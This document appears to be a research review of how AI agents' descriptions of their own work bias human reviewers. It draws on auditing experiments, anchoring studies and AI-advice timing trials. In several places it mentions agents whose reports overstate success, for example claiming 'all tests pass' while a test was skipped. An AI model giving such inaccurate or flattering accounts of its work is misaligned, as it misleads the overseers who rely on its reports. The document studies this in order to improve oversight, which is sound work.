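|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report read | 37% | 60% | 10 | 1 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Reassuring report | 5% | 60% | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Reassuring report that also shows where to look | 5% | 80% | 10 | 0.33 | 0.4 | Yes, narrowly |
| No report read, but others bear four-fifths of the loss | 37% | 60% | 2 | 1 | 0.44 | No |

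Skipping the inspection is sometimes the right choice. If only 5% of changes with such a report are faulty, the report has saved the reviewer a mostly wasted hour. But if the true rate is still 37%, the reviewer saves an hour and loses 2.2 hours on average. The report is therefore harmful when it lowers the reviewer's estimate of the fault rate by more than it should. This is a real risk with agents, since most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated success. A reviewer may also skip a worthwhile inspection without having read any report, if customers bear most of the loss (last row of the table).

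If reviewers miss faults because they save effort, those who read the report first should spend less time on the work or open fewer files. When they look in the right place, they should recognise a fault as well as reviewers who haven't read the report. They should also check more when errors have serious consequences or checking is easy. If the cause is anchoring or the curse of knowledge, a reviewer could spend just as long on the work, look straight at the faulty line and still not see the problem.

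### AI reviewers that checked everything or nothing

An experiment with AI reviewers separated the decision to check a figure from the ability to recognise an error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief gave nine figures, and some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole brief.

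Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check counted as 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. This is the formula above with d equal to 1, because a full check should find any error.

The reviewer checked either everything or nothing in 96% of 120 reviews when Lijo told it the true error rate. At 2%, it checked nothing about three-quarters of the time. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. This is close to what the formula recommends, although a single lookup would sometimes have been better than either.

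Lijo then misstated the track record in the reviewer's instructions, giving an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it made at least one lookup in every review of the same drafts, and no errors got through. Based on the time values assigned to checks and missed errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in missed errors.

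The extra misses all happened because the reviewer didn't look up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. Across these two conditions and a third, it corrected the error all 20 times it looked up such a line, and all 16 errors that got through were in briefs where it hadn't. In the third condition, Lijo kept the false 3% but told the reviewer to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified but then checked nothing, and errors got through in 17.5% of the briefs.

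This is good evidence that reassurance can cause misses purely by reducing effort, at least in one model whose instructions stated the costs. It is weaker evidence against the other explanations. Comparing two numbers leaves little room for misinterpretation, whereas someone reviewing the login code could look directly at the counter and fail to realise that a new session resets it. The reviewer in the experiment also read a stated error rate rather than an agent's description of its work, so no specific claim could have steered its attention.

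### How a report can help reviewers find faults

The opposing account is that a report makes searching easier. Reviewers of large changes have limited time, and a description of the purpose and the main files helps them find their way around faster. It can also help them notice a fault. If an agent deletes a security check, reviewers may not be able to tell from the code alone whether anybody wanted that, but they can compare the deletion with the stated purpose. The ten reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed used descriptions in roughly this way.

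A mathematical model from Lijo's paper shows how much this could be worth. Let q be the chance that the work contains a fault, and let κ be the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. After V minutes of checking, the chance that a fault is present and still undiscovered is q × e^(−V/κ). In the next minute, the reviewer finds it with a probability of about 1/κ times that amount. Finding it saves M − R minutes, where M is the cost of a missed fault and R the cost of a repair. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute, which is when

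chance of an undiscovered fault = κ / (M − R)

With κ = 5 minutes, M = 600 and R = 10, this comes to 0.85%. If a report halved κ by telling the reviewer where to look, it would also halve the rate of missed faults, to about 0.42%. In this model, that rate doesn't depend on the original error rate q, as long as q is high enough for checking to be worthwhile. A reviewer who correctly learns that the work is better than usual therefore finishes sooner but lets through faults at the same rate.

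False reassurance does far more damage. If the reviewer believes the error rate is a tenth of what it really is but still does some checking, they miss ten times as many faults. Even if the report also halved κ, they would miss about 4.2%, five times the rate without the report. Excessive suspicion wastes less time. With the original numbers, underestimating the error rate tenfold wastes an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed faults, while overestimating it tenfold wastes about 7.

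Lijo did not test the prediction that easier checking reduces misses. The model also assumes that the reviewer is equally quick to find any fault, but an agent's report will mostly point to what the agent thought about. Reviewers may find faults there sooner and take longer to find the ones the agent overlooked. A report could therefore raise the overall detection rate while making the least expected faults harder to find.

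### Missing more faults without judging less well

If reviewers who read the report first detected fewer faults, they might have become worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones, or they might only have become less willing to object. In signal detection theory, a reviewer flags every change that seems suspicious enough to pass a threshold. Faulty changes look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the groups. A reviewer who becomes less willing to object has a higher threshold, which lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate but leaves d′ unchanged.

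Say that artifact-first reviewers detect 60% of faulty changes and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones, while report-first reviewers detect 45% and wrongly flag 11%:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84 ≈ 1.1

d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.11) = −0.13 + 1.23 ≈ 1.1

Both groups discriminate equally well, although one group's detection rate is 15 percentage points higher. If the report had reduced the reviewers' discrimination, detection would have fallen without a matching fall in false alarms. For example, a detection rate of 45% with 20% false alarms gives a d′ of only 0.7.

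Which threshold is better depends on how much time is lost to missed faults and false alarms. Out of 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, the artifact-first reviewers would find 12 faults and raise 16 false alarms. The report-first reviewers would find 9 faults and raise about 9 false alarms. If a missed fault wastes ten hours and a false alarm wastes one, the artifact-first threshold is better, because finding three more faults saves 30 hours and the extra false alarms waste about 7. If each false alarm wastes five hours, the report-first threshold is better, because the extra false alarms waste about 35 hours.

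People seem to raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a concern in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where targets turn up in well under 1% of cases. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 10%, participants' detection rate fell from 58% to 40%, but their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. These averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 2.3 at both rates. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* likewise attributes the extra misses mainly to a higher threshold, with very little change in sensitivity.

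But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people missed more targets when targets were rare, with no change in false alarms, possibly because false alarms were already infrequent. A reassuring report might shift a reviewer's threshold for flagging faults by making them seem rare, and some cues do affect how readily AI code reviewers flag problems. The effect may not be the same size as in a search for shapes on a screen.

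Reviewers who put in less effort can appear to have become less discerning. Suppose the artifact-first reviewers above start approving a quarter of all changes without looking. Their detection rate falls from 60% to 45% and their false alarm rate from 20% to 15%, so their d′ drops to 0.9, even though they are as good as before whenever they look. Experimenters should therefore record which parts of the work reviewers open and for how long, as well as counting hits and false alarms.

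### From estimating numbers to finding faults

Most research on anchoring concerns numerical estimates. One recent experiment is particularly relevant because it varied the order in which people saw information. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) recruited 312 people and analysed answers from 289. Participants estimated eight quantities, including the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. One group saw a number that was clearly too high or too low, then read background information, then gave an estimate. The other group read the background information before seeing the number.

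Wu and colleagues measured anchoring by dividing the estimate's distance from the anchor by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. People who saw the anchor before the background averaged 0.51, and those who saw it afterward averaged 0.68. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 200, these scores would correspond to estimates of about 149 and 132. The anchor influenced the second group less, even though they had seen it more recently.

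Wu and colleagues report a difference of d = 0.52, about half a standard deviation. Their means and test statistic imply a larger effect, between 0.76 and 0.79, so the exact size is uncertain. In a second experiment, with 175 people, the order mattered more when participants had to remember a six-digit number rather than a two-digit one. If the same is true of reviewers, reading order could matter most when they have a lot to keep in mind, as they often do with large code changes.

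This supports the idea that reading the artifact first would weaken the report's influence. However, both groups in the experiment saw the anchor before giving any estimate, whereas artifact-first reviewers would record a judgment before reading the report, so the report could not affect that judgment. The experiment is closer to a looser procedure in which a reviewer reads the code, then the report, and then decides.

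There are also good reasons to doubt that fault-finding works like estimation. An estimate can move a little towards an anchor, but a reviewer either notices a fault, such as a counter that resets with each session, or misses it. Röseler and colleagues tested anchoring with a choice between two options instead of an open numerical answer. Participants saw a hint such as "There are more than 15", then a grid of letters for two seconds, and then chose between two possible counts of the letter b. The hints did not significantly affect how often they were right. But the study had only 60 participants instead of the planned 100, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and the results leaned slightly in the expected direction.

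Reviewers can also check a report against the work itself, whereas people guessing the length of a river in an anchoring experiment have only memory and perhaps a few background facts. This should make a false claim easier to resist, at least if the reviewer checks. But anchors in experiments are often random or obviously wrong, such as a number from a wheel of fortune, and an agent's report is neither. The agent did the work, so it is sensible to give its account some weight, and a reviewer may follow it more readily than a random number. Some of what looks like anchoring on a report would then be a reasonable use of evidence.

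The carry-over should be strongest where the reviewer has to produce a number, such as the revenue growth that an agent's analysis should have found. It is less certain where the reviewer has to find a hidden fault in code. Financial auditing falls between the two, because auditors estimate what a client's figures should be and then look for the cause of any difference. In *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) used selective accessibility to predict how seeing the client's figures first would affect both steps.

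## Experiments with financial auditors who did or did not see the client's figures first

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and outside auditors judge whether the accounts are right. The managers know far more about the business than the auditors, but have reasons to present it favourably. Someone reviewing an agent's work is in a similar position to an auditor, because the party that knows most about the work is also the party under review. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, call management the "first mover" and the auditor the "second mover".

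An unaudited balance is a figure that the client has reported but the auditors have not yet checked. Auditors can check it with an analytical procedure, which *When Judgment Counts* (Bell and Wright, 1997) describes as working out what the balance should be, comparing this expectation with the reported balance, and investigating any significant difference. The difference may come from a real change in the business or a misstatement in the accounts.

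The expectation is independent if the auditor forms it without using the reported figure, for instance from earlier years' audited accounts. An expectation based partly on the reported figure is a poor test of that figure. Bell and Wright give the example of a company that reports stable figures after a year when business conditions changed. An auditor who starts from those figures will expect no change, and so will miss that the figures should have changed.

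Auditors can usually see the client's unaudited figures when they estimate what those figures should be. Pike and colleagues tested whether this makes them worse at finding an error.

### A $1 million error in gross profit

Fifty-nine audit seniors, who had four years of experience on average, completed the task at a training session run by one of the four largest international accounting firms.

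The case came from a real audit. A manufacturer had reported gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) of $20.026 million, up 15.33% on the previous year. The reported figure was $1 million too high because management had not properly adjusted the standard costs (preset estimates of what products cost to make) in the company's books to match actual costs.

All the auditors received background information, some financial ratios and three years of audited accounts. Thirty-one of them, chosen at random, also received the current year's unaudited accounts, including gross profit, and the other 28 did not. Everyone then wrote down the gross profit they expected.

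After that, both groups had the current year's accounts. The auditors read that the audit manager considered the change in gross profit significant and wanted it investigated. They rated five possible causes, then read the results of five audit procedures, one for each cause, and ranked them by relevance. Two causes were harmless (cheaper raw materials and a shift towards more profitable products), and three were errors (purchases recorded in the wrong period, standard costs that nobody had updated, and misallocated administration costs). No single result was conclusive. Finally, the auditors chose the most likely cause and rated how reasonable the reported figure was.

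| Measure | Saw the accounts before estimating (31 auditors) | Saw the accounts after estimating (28 auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.736 million | $18.091 million |
| First rating of the reported figure (1 = misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.52 | 4.29 |
| Ranked the most relevant evidence first | 6 (19%) | 16 (57%) |
| Chose the correct cause | 4 (12.9%) | 15 (53.6%) |
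| Final rating of the reported figure | 6.16 | 5.14 |

Auditors who saw the accounts late were about four times as likely to find the correct cause as those who saw them early. The difference was 41 percentage points, but the groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 63 points. About 65% of the auditors who saw the accounts early wrongly settled on a harmless cause, compared with about 15% of those who saw them late. Most of the late group suspected some kind of error, even when they picked the wrong one.

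This design is unusually close to the experiment that would show whether reading an agent's report first makes reviewers miss faults. Both groups wrote down an estimate, so the effort of writing one cannot explain the difference between them. Because both groups also saw the client's figures before their final judgment, the experiment tests delaying the figures, which is a milder measure than hiding them.

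### How the early figure affected the investigation

The curse-of-knowledge weight that Camerer and colleagues used can also describe these estimates. It gives the share of the distance from the uninformed estimate to the client's figure that the other group's average covered:

w = (19.736 − 18.091) / (20.026 − 18.091) ≈ 0.85

An analytical procedure works by exposing a gap between the expectation and the reported figure, and this weight shrinks the gap:

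remaining gap = (1 − w) × (reported figure − independent estimate)

The gap between the averages fell from $1.94 million to $0.29 million, which is much smaller than the error. Individual auditors' estimates varied more than this suggests. In the group that saw the accounts early, they differed from the client's figure by an average of $0.78 million, whether above or below it.

The early group's average was slightly closer to the correct gross profit of about $19.03 million. It was $0.71 million too high, while the other group's average was $0.94 million too low. The other group's independent estimates were still more useful for checking the accounts, because they did not share the client's error. A reviewer's own rough idea of what a piece of work should contain might be valuable for the same reason, even if the agent knows the subject better.

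Seeing the figure early also affected how the auditors rated the possible causes. On a ten-point scale, those who had seen it rated the harmless causes 6.58 on average and the errors 4.73. The other group's averages were 5.81 and 5.17, which did not differ significantly from each other. The two groups' ratings of the errors did not differ significantly either, so seeing the figure early seems mainly to have made the harmless causes look more plausible.

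Of the six auditors in the early group who ranked the most relevant evidence first, only two chose the correct cause, compared with 14 of the 16 who did so in the other group. Six people are too few to support a strong conclusion, but this suggests that an early claim can affect what people conclude from evidence as well as whether they notice it.

Pike and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They combined each auditor's ratings of the correct cause and its evidence into a 25-point score. Auditors who saw the accounts late scored about 3.1 points higher, and each additional point went with a final rating of the client's figure 0.23 points lower. Multiplying these two numbers gives an indirect effect of about −0.7, out of a total effect of −1.02. The remaining −0.30 was not statistically significant.

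This result fits selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind knowledge consistent with it. It is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the auditors weren't randomly assigned to value the right evidence. Some may have rated that evidence highly because they already suspected the figure was wrong.

Saving effort is a less convincing explanation here because the two groups reported similar effort, they had no time limit, and the materials took them through every cause and piece of evidence. People can misjudge their own effort, but an auditor could not easily have skipped the relevant page.

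### What one case can establish

The most important limitation is that the client's figure was always wrong, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms. Some of the late group's success might come from being quicker to suspect an error. Their average estimate was $0.94 million below even the correct figure, so they might well have questioned accurate accounts too. But being quicker to suspect an error would not by itself explain why they picked the right error out of three, or why so many ranked the right evidence first.

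The early group also received all of the current year's accounts, not just gross profit. An auditor who used the reported sales to estimate profit would have had a fairly sensible reason for arriving at a different figure. The estimates therefore reflect both the influence of the reported gross profit and the use of the client's other figures.

Other features of the experiment could have made the effect larger or smaller than it would be in practice. Only about half the auditors had experience with manufacturers, and none knew this client, which may have made them rely more on the client's figures. In real audits, a superior might catch the mistake later. Pike and colleagues also suggest that under time pressure, more of the auditors who saw the accounts late would behave like those who saw them first.

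On the other hand, the manager's request forced every auditor to investigate. In an ordinary audit, an auditor whose expectation was close to the client's figure might have accepted it without investigating. The list of causes also included three errors, and some auditors might not have thought of any themselves. Pike and colleagues suspect that, without the list, auditors who had seen the figures early would have come up with mostly harmless explanations.

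### Earlier experiments on auditors' estimates

Researchers had known for three decades that auditors' estimates drift towards the client's figures. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments*, Kinney and Uecker (1982) found a pattern consistent with anchoring both when audit seniors estimated balances and when they drew conclusions from samples. They suggested that it may be important for auditors to form expectations without considering the recorded values.

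The effect seems to weaken when people have other information to use. In Biggs and Wild (1985), *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, practising auditors' estimates also leaned towards the unaudited figures, but less so when they had more audited information. An agent's description of its work may similarly have less influence on a reviewer who knows the software project well.

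A biased estimate does not always lead to a missed investigation. In *Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, Heintz and White (1989) gave auditors figures from earlier years, either alone or with nine months of unaudited figures for the current year. They asked for an estimate and the range within which the auditor would accept the client's figure without investigating. The unaudited figures influenced the estimates, especially when they reversed a trend or fell from earlier years. But they had only a limited effect on whether an investigation would follow, because the acceptable ranges apparently changed too, partly offsetting the effect on the estimates.

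As an invented example, suppose the client reports 100. An auditor who has not seen this figure expects 90 and would accept anything from 82 to 98. An auditor who has seen it expects 96 but would accept only 93 to 99. Both would investigate, despite their different estimates, because 100 is outside both ranges.

According to Pike and colleagues, these three early studies found that auditors with biased expectations asked for more information about as often as the others did. The researchers never supplied that information, so they could not see how auditors would have interpreted it. The gross profit experiment suggests that the bias can still do harm later, when auditors interpret what they find.

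Auditors also have a reason to use the client's figure, since an estimate that takes it into account will usually be closer to the truth if the figure is usually accurate. In *Strategic Considerations For Unaudited Account Values*, Wild and Biggs (1990) used a mathematical model of audit cost and risk to examine this. They concluded that using the client's figure to estimate a balance is effective only when that figure is within tolerable error, meaning close enough to the truth for the auditor to accept it. But the auditor is there to find out whether the figure is that close, and so can't assume it when making the estimate. Reviewers have the same problem with an agent's report.

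### When management supplies a judgment or an explanation

Most of what agents write is prose, and a claim such as "this edge case is harmless" is more like a manager's opinion than a profit figure.

Earley and colleagues had auditors assess problems in a company's internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to prevent errors in its accounts. Knowing how severe management considered the problems influenced the auditors' own initial assessments. The researchers designed the experiment to distinguish deliberate use of management's classifications from unintentional influence, and they found that the influence was unintentional.

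The researchers also tested a remedy in which auditors evaluated and wrote down how likely the control problem was to affect the financial statements and how large the effect would be. This reduced management's influence without withholding its opinion from the auditors.

In the login example, a reviewer could write down how likely an attacker is to get past the limit and how much harm that would do. To estimate the likelihood, the reviewer has to think about how an attacker would try, which might lead them to the new sessions. A reviewer who only rates the change as safe or unsafe can copy the rating from the agent's message. This remedy would probably help most when the reviewer has already found a problem and must judge how serious it is, since that is what the auditors were doing.

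In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) had auditors assess whether a company was likely to stay in business, known as a going-concern judgment. Wilks told some of them the view of the partner in charge of the audit before they evaluated the evidence, and told the others afterwards. Those who learned the partner's view first judged individual pieces of evidence to be more consistent with it, and their overall judgments agreed with it more.

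This is some of the best evidence that reading order affects conclusions as well as numerical estimates. Both groups knew the partner's view by the time they gave their judgment, so a wish to please the partner cannot easily explain the whole difference. In a second experiment, auditors predicted that subordinates would agree with their superiors, but did not expect it to matter when the subordinates learned their superiors' views. People who design review procedures may also overlook this effect.

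Green (2004), in *Impact of the timing of receipt of an inherited explanation*, reports contrary evidence. Auditors investigating a change in a client's accounts received an explanation for it that involved no error, either before or after listing possible explanations of their own. Those who received it first listed more explanations that involved no error, which Green calls a "facilitation effect".

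However, the timing of the explanation had no significant effect on how auditors searched for and evaluated information, or on whether they chose the correct cause. Auditors also initially considered the explanation more likely when they received it late, the opposite of what a simple argument for delaying it would predict.

Withholding the explanation altogether did not clearly help either. Auditors who never received it were less likely to choose the cause it gave, but they did not find the correct one significantly more often. They seem to have chosen other wrong causes instead.

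The contrast with the gross profit experiment is hard to explain because Pike and colleagues adapted a case that Green had also used in an earlier version. One likely reason for the different results is that the experiments delayed different things. The earlier version told auditors from the start that the change in the accounts needed investigating, so they had reason to be suspicious before they received the explanation. The later version let some auditors form an expectation before they knew the client's figure. If this is the reason, delay helps mainly when it lets reviewers form a view of what the work should look like, and helps less when they are already looking for a problem. But nobody has compared the two kinds of delay in one experiment, and a nonsignificant result may also come from having too few participants.

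### Experience, accountability and warnings

If experienced reviewers could resist a misleading report, organisations could assign them to the important reviews and still let them read the report first. Kaplan, O'Donnell and Arel (2008) offer some evidence that experience helps in *The influence of auditor experience on the persuasiveness of information*. They had audit seniors assess the reliability of a client's controls. Less experienced seniors gave more favourable assessments when management's own assessment was favourable, but highly experienced seniors were not swayed. The researchers concluded that auditors learn to recognise persuasion as they gain experience.

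Reeve, Holmes and colleagues likewise found, in *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement* (2001), that relevant audit experience reduced the curse of knowledge when auditors in Sydney evaluated internal controls. But Kennedy's experiments, published in 1995, found the curse of knowledge in both auditors and business students, which Pike and colleagues take to mean that experience does not overcome the bias.

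Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Both favourable results concern internal controls, where an experienced auditor may have seen many similar weaknesses. Kennedy's experiments involved going-concern judgments and estimates of balances, where such familiarity may help less. Experience reviewing people's code may also not transfer fully to reviewing agents' code, because agents can introduce faults that a human colleague rarely would.

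Another possible remedy is to make people answerable for their judgments. Kennedy, in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, explains that this should reduce biases that people accept to save effort, because having to justify a judgment gives them a reason to try harder. Trying harder does not remove biases that come from information people already have in their heads.

The results matched this prediction. Having to justify their judgments stopped business students from overweighting the most recent information. Professional auditors did not overweight it to begin with, possibly because they are used to justifying themselves. But having to justify their judgments did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group. Recording who approved an agent's work might therefore discourage people from approving it unread, but do little to help a reviewer who reads it carefully with the agent's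 claims in mind.

Accountability can make the problem worse when reviewers answer to someone who has already expressed a view. In a later set of three experiments, Pike, Curtis and Chui gave auditors a number from their manager before they assessed a client's risks. Both experienced and inexperienced auditors moved towards the manager's number, but inexperienced auditors moved more. Inexperienced auditors' judgments were closer to those of experienced auditors when they evaluated general risk factors first. When they were less accountable and were prompted to think carefully, their judgments were consistent with those of experienced auditors who had not heard the manager's view. However, agreement with experienced auditors is only a proxy for accuracy.

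Telling people to be careful seems to do little. Pike and colleagues cite McDaniel and Kinney (1995), *Expectation-Formation Guidance in the Auditors Review of Interim Financial Information*, as evidence that instructions alone cannot overcome the influence of the client's figures.

A more specific task can work better. In the third of the 1995 experiments, Kennedy eliminated the curse of knowledge by having people explain why a particular outcome might not occur, a technique called counterexplanation. A code reviewer could use this technique by describing how an attacker might make more than five attempts despite the limit the agent reports.

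However, Chung (1997), in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, found that the technique made accurate judgments less accurate, even though it improved inaccurate ones. Auditors who had judged an inventory balance were asked to argue against their first judgment before making a final one. If most of an agent's changes are sound, arguing against every approval could create enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit of catching more faults.

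Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review*, studied reviewers who checked a colleague's documented audit work instead of auditing the client themselves. Instructing them to write review notes made them more likely to accept a client's harmless explanation when the accounts contained a misstatement. A decision aid that helped them recall what to consider made this less likely. Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention the reviewers needed to consider other explanations.

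This can be reconciled with the result of Earley and colleagues, whose auditors did better when they documented their reasoning. Those auditors recorded the likelihood and size of a particular problem's effect, which was most of what they had to think about anyway, whereas review notes can cover anything from a missing reference to untidy presentation. Having reviewers of agents' work write general comments on a form could therefore do harm, even if having them write down what happens on the sixth login attempt would help.

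The reviewing role may offer some protection. Ballou cites work by Libby and Trotman in which reviewers remembered more information that conflicted with the preparer's conclusion than supported it. Checking someone else's work may make people more critical than producing their own estimate does, and people who receive agents' work are usually checking it.

### From accounts to agents' reports

The client's figures influenced auditors even though they are trained to doubt what a client reports and know that the client has an interest in the outcome. Software developers mostly lack this training, so an agent's plausible account would probably influence them too, although many say they distrust AI-written code.

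The source of a claim also matters. *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, a dissertation that builds on the experiment with partners' views, found that auditors distorted evidence only towards the view of a superior. A second study found that the distortion was strongest when the superior was clearly an expert and disappeared when there were signs that the superior lacked expertise. An agent works for the reviewer, which should make its opinion easier to dismiss. But a reviewer who believes the agent is the better programmer might treat its report more like an expert's. The report's influence could then grow as agents improve, and do the most damage when a usually excellent agent is wrong.

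Financial audits differ most from reviews of an agent's work in what is being checked. The client's figure is both the claim and a large part of the work that the auditor has to check. Auditors who saw it late had first formed an expectation from the company's history, without inspecting any finished work. Artifact-first review starts with the finished code, which can also suggest an answer. A reviewer who reads a tidy counter that stops at five may start to think in terms of sessions even without reading the agent's message. A closer equivalent to the auditors' procedure would be to write down what a correct solution must do before opening either the code or the message. For the login task, that list would include a limit that applies to the account however the attacker connects.

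Agents' work is also easier to check directly. The auditors could not recompute gross profit and had to interpret five inconclusive pieces of evidence. A reviewer who doubts "all tests pass" can run the tests, and the skipped one will show up whatever the reviewer expected. The auditing results should therefore apply more to claims that need judgment, such as that a change is safe to release or that a skipped test does not matter, than to claims a reviewer can check by running a command.

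Delaying an agent's report can also leave reviewers without background they need. The auditors in the gross profit experiment had all the necessary background from the start, but a code reviewer may depend on the description to know what a change is for.

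## Experiments on seeing AI advice before or after forming a judgment

In the auditing experiments, the claims came from people. Researchers have also varied when people see advice from an AI system, mostly using one of two designs. In a one-step design, a person sees the case and the advice together and gives a single answer. In a two-step design, the person records a provisional answer, then sees the advice and can change it. The two-step design is close to artifact-first review. The one-step design only roughly matches report-first review, because the person sees the advice with the case, not before it.

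An experiment can show whether order matters only if some participants see the advice before answering and others see it after. Many recent studies with language models have everyone answer first, because this shows who changed their mind. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) had all participants answer first and varied whether the AI sometimes declined to advise. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), everyone chose a pension portfolio before seeing one that a GPT model recommended. These studies measure how people respond to advice after answering, but not how they would have answered if they had seen it first.

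### Measuring how far people follow advice

When the answer is a number, researchers often measure influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and changes the answer to 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely. If they moved away from the advice, to 15%, it would be −0.25.

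Giving advice a high weight can be reasonable. According to the literature reviewed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, but people typically move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Researchers need to know how good the advice was to tell whether people relied on it too much.

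The measure also requires a first answer, which people in a one-step design never give. Researchers comparing the two designs therefore usually count how often each group's final answers match the AI's advice, ideally counting right and wrong advice separately.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most informative comparison because its participants were experts doing a version of their normal job. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-rays. The other eight made provisional diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output.

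The two-step group, who committed to a judgment first, agreed with the AI slightly less often than the one-step group (on 89% of findings compared with 91%). Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, so responses to the flagged ones are more informative. The one-step group marked 71% of those as present, compared with 65% in the two-step group.

The flag seems to have caused much of this difference. Radiologists in the one-step group identified 20% of the findings the AI rated just below the 60% cutoff and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the cutoff, so the one-step group's jump of 28 percentage points is hard to explain by what was visible in the X-rays.

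Agreeing with the AI helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. The researchers checked this on findings where they expected experts to disagree least, since the correct answer was most reliable there:

| Accuracy of final diagnoses | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Committed first | 94% | 66% |

Committing to a judgment first therefore lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points when the advice was right and raised it by 4 when the advice was wrong. If these small differences are real, the two designs are equally accurate when the AI is right two-thirds of the time, and delaying the advice lowers accuracy when the AI is right more often than that. Across all findings, this AI was right 94% of the time, and both groups were slightly less accurate than the AI.

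Overall, the two groups performed almost identically. The one-step group missed 16% of the findings that were present and wrongly reported 8% of those that were absent, compared with 17% and 9% in the two-step group. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4 for the one-step group and 2.3 for the two-step group. The experiment was too small to detect differences of this size, so it doesn't establish which order is better on average.

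After seeing the AI's advice, radiologists in the two-step group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they had initially disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished decision takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. The two-step group rated the advice helpful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group, although this difference was not statistically significant.

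Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice did not take longer, which surprised the researchers. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. But times varied widely between individuals, and the group that committed first may have saved time by barely looking at the advice.

The difference between the groups almost disappeared for critical findings. The one-step group identified 67% of flagged critical findings and the two-step group 65%, compared with 76% and 65% for non-critical findings. This fits the idea that people rely on a claim to save effort and check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. However, the researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the main results.

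The experiment had other weaknesses. Five of the 24 radiologists selected did not finish. A diagnosis counted as correct if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it, and the researchers deliberately picked images on which the panel disagreed. Participants had no medical history for the dogs and knew their answers would not affect treatment.

### Mixed results on timing

Earlier experiments with members of the public also found small or inconsistent effects. In one of three that Fogliato and colleagues describe, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that making people record a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation slightly improved their predictions. In another, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) used a similar design to study how people assess a defendant's risk of re-arrest, and detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance.

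*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) casts doubt on that null result by reanalyzing the experiment. It compares people's decisions with those of an ideally rational person who has the same information. This benchmark differed between the two conditions, so similar raw scores did not mean that people had used the advice equally well. By this standard, people who predicted before seeing the advice relied on the AI more appropriately. The advantage appears only under this particular definition of good reliance, but the reanalysis makes the 2021 experiment poor evidence that order makes no difference.

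The third experiment gives the clearest support for delay. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think about a case before accepting advice. These reduced overreliance on the AI more than explaining its recommendations did. Fogliato and colleagues report that people in the two-step version followed wrong advice less. But participants' preferences conflicted with their performance, and the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. If an organisation introduces delay, reviewers may therefore dislike it, and those who least enjoy effortful thinking may benefit least.

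Forcing people to think does not always improve their accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts, a task closer to reviewing an agent's work. One forcing design, Assumptions, appeared to improve accuracy, but the advantage was not uniform after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

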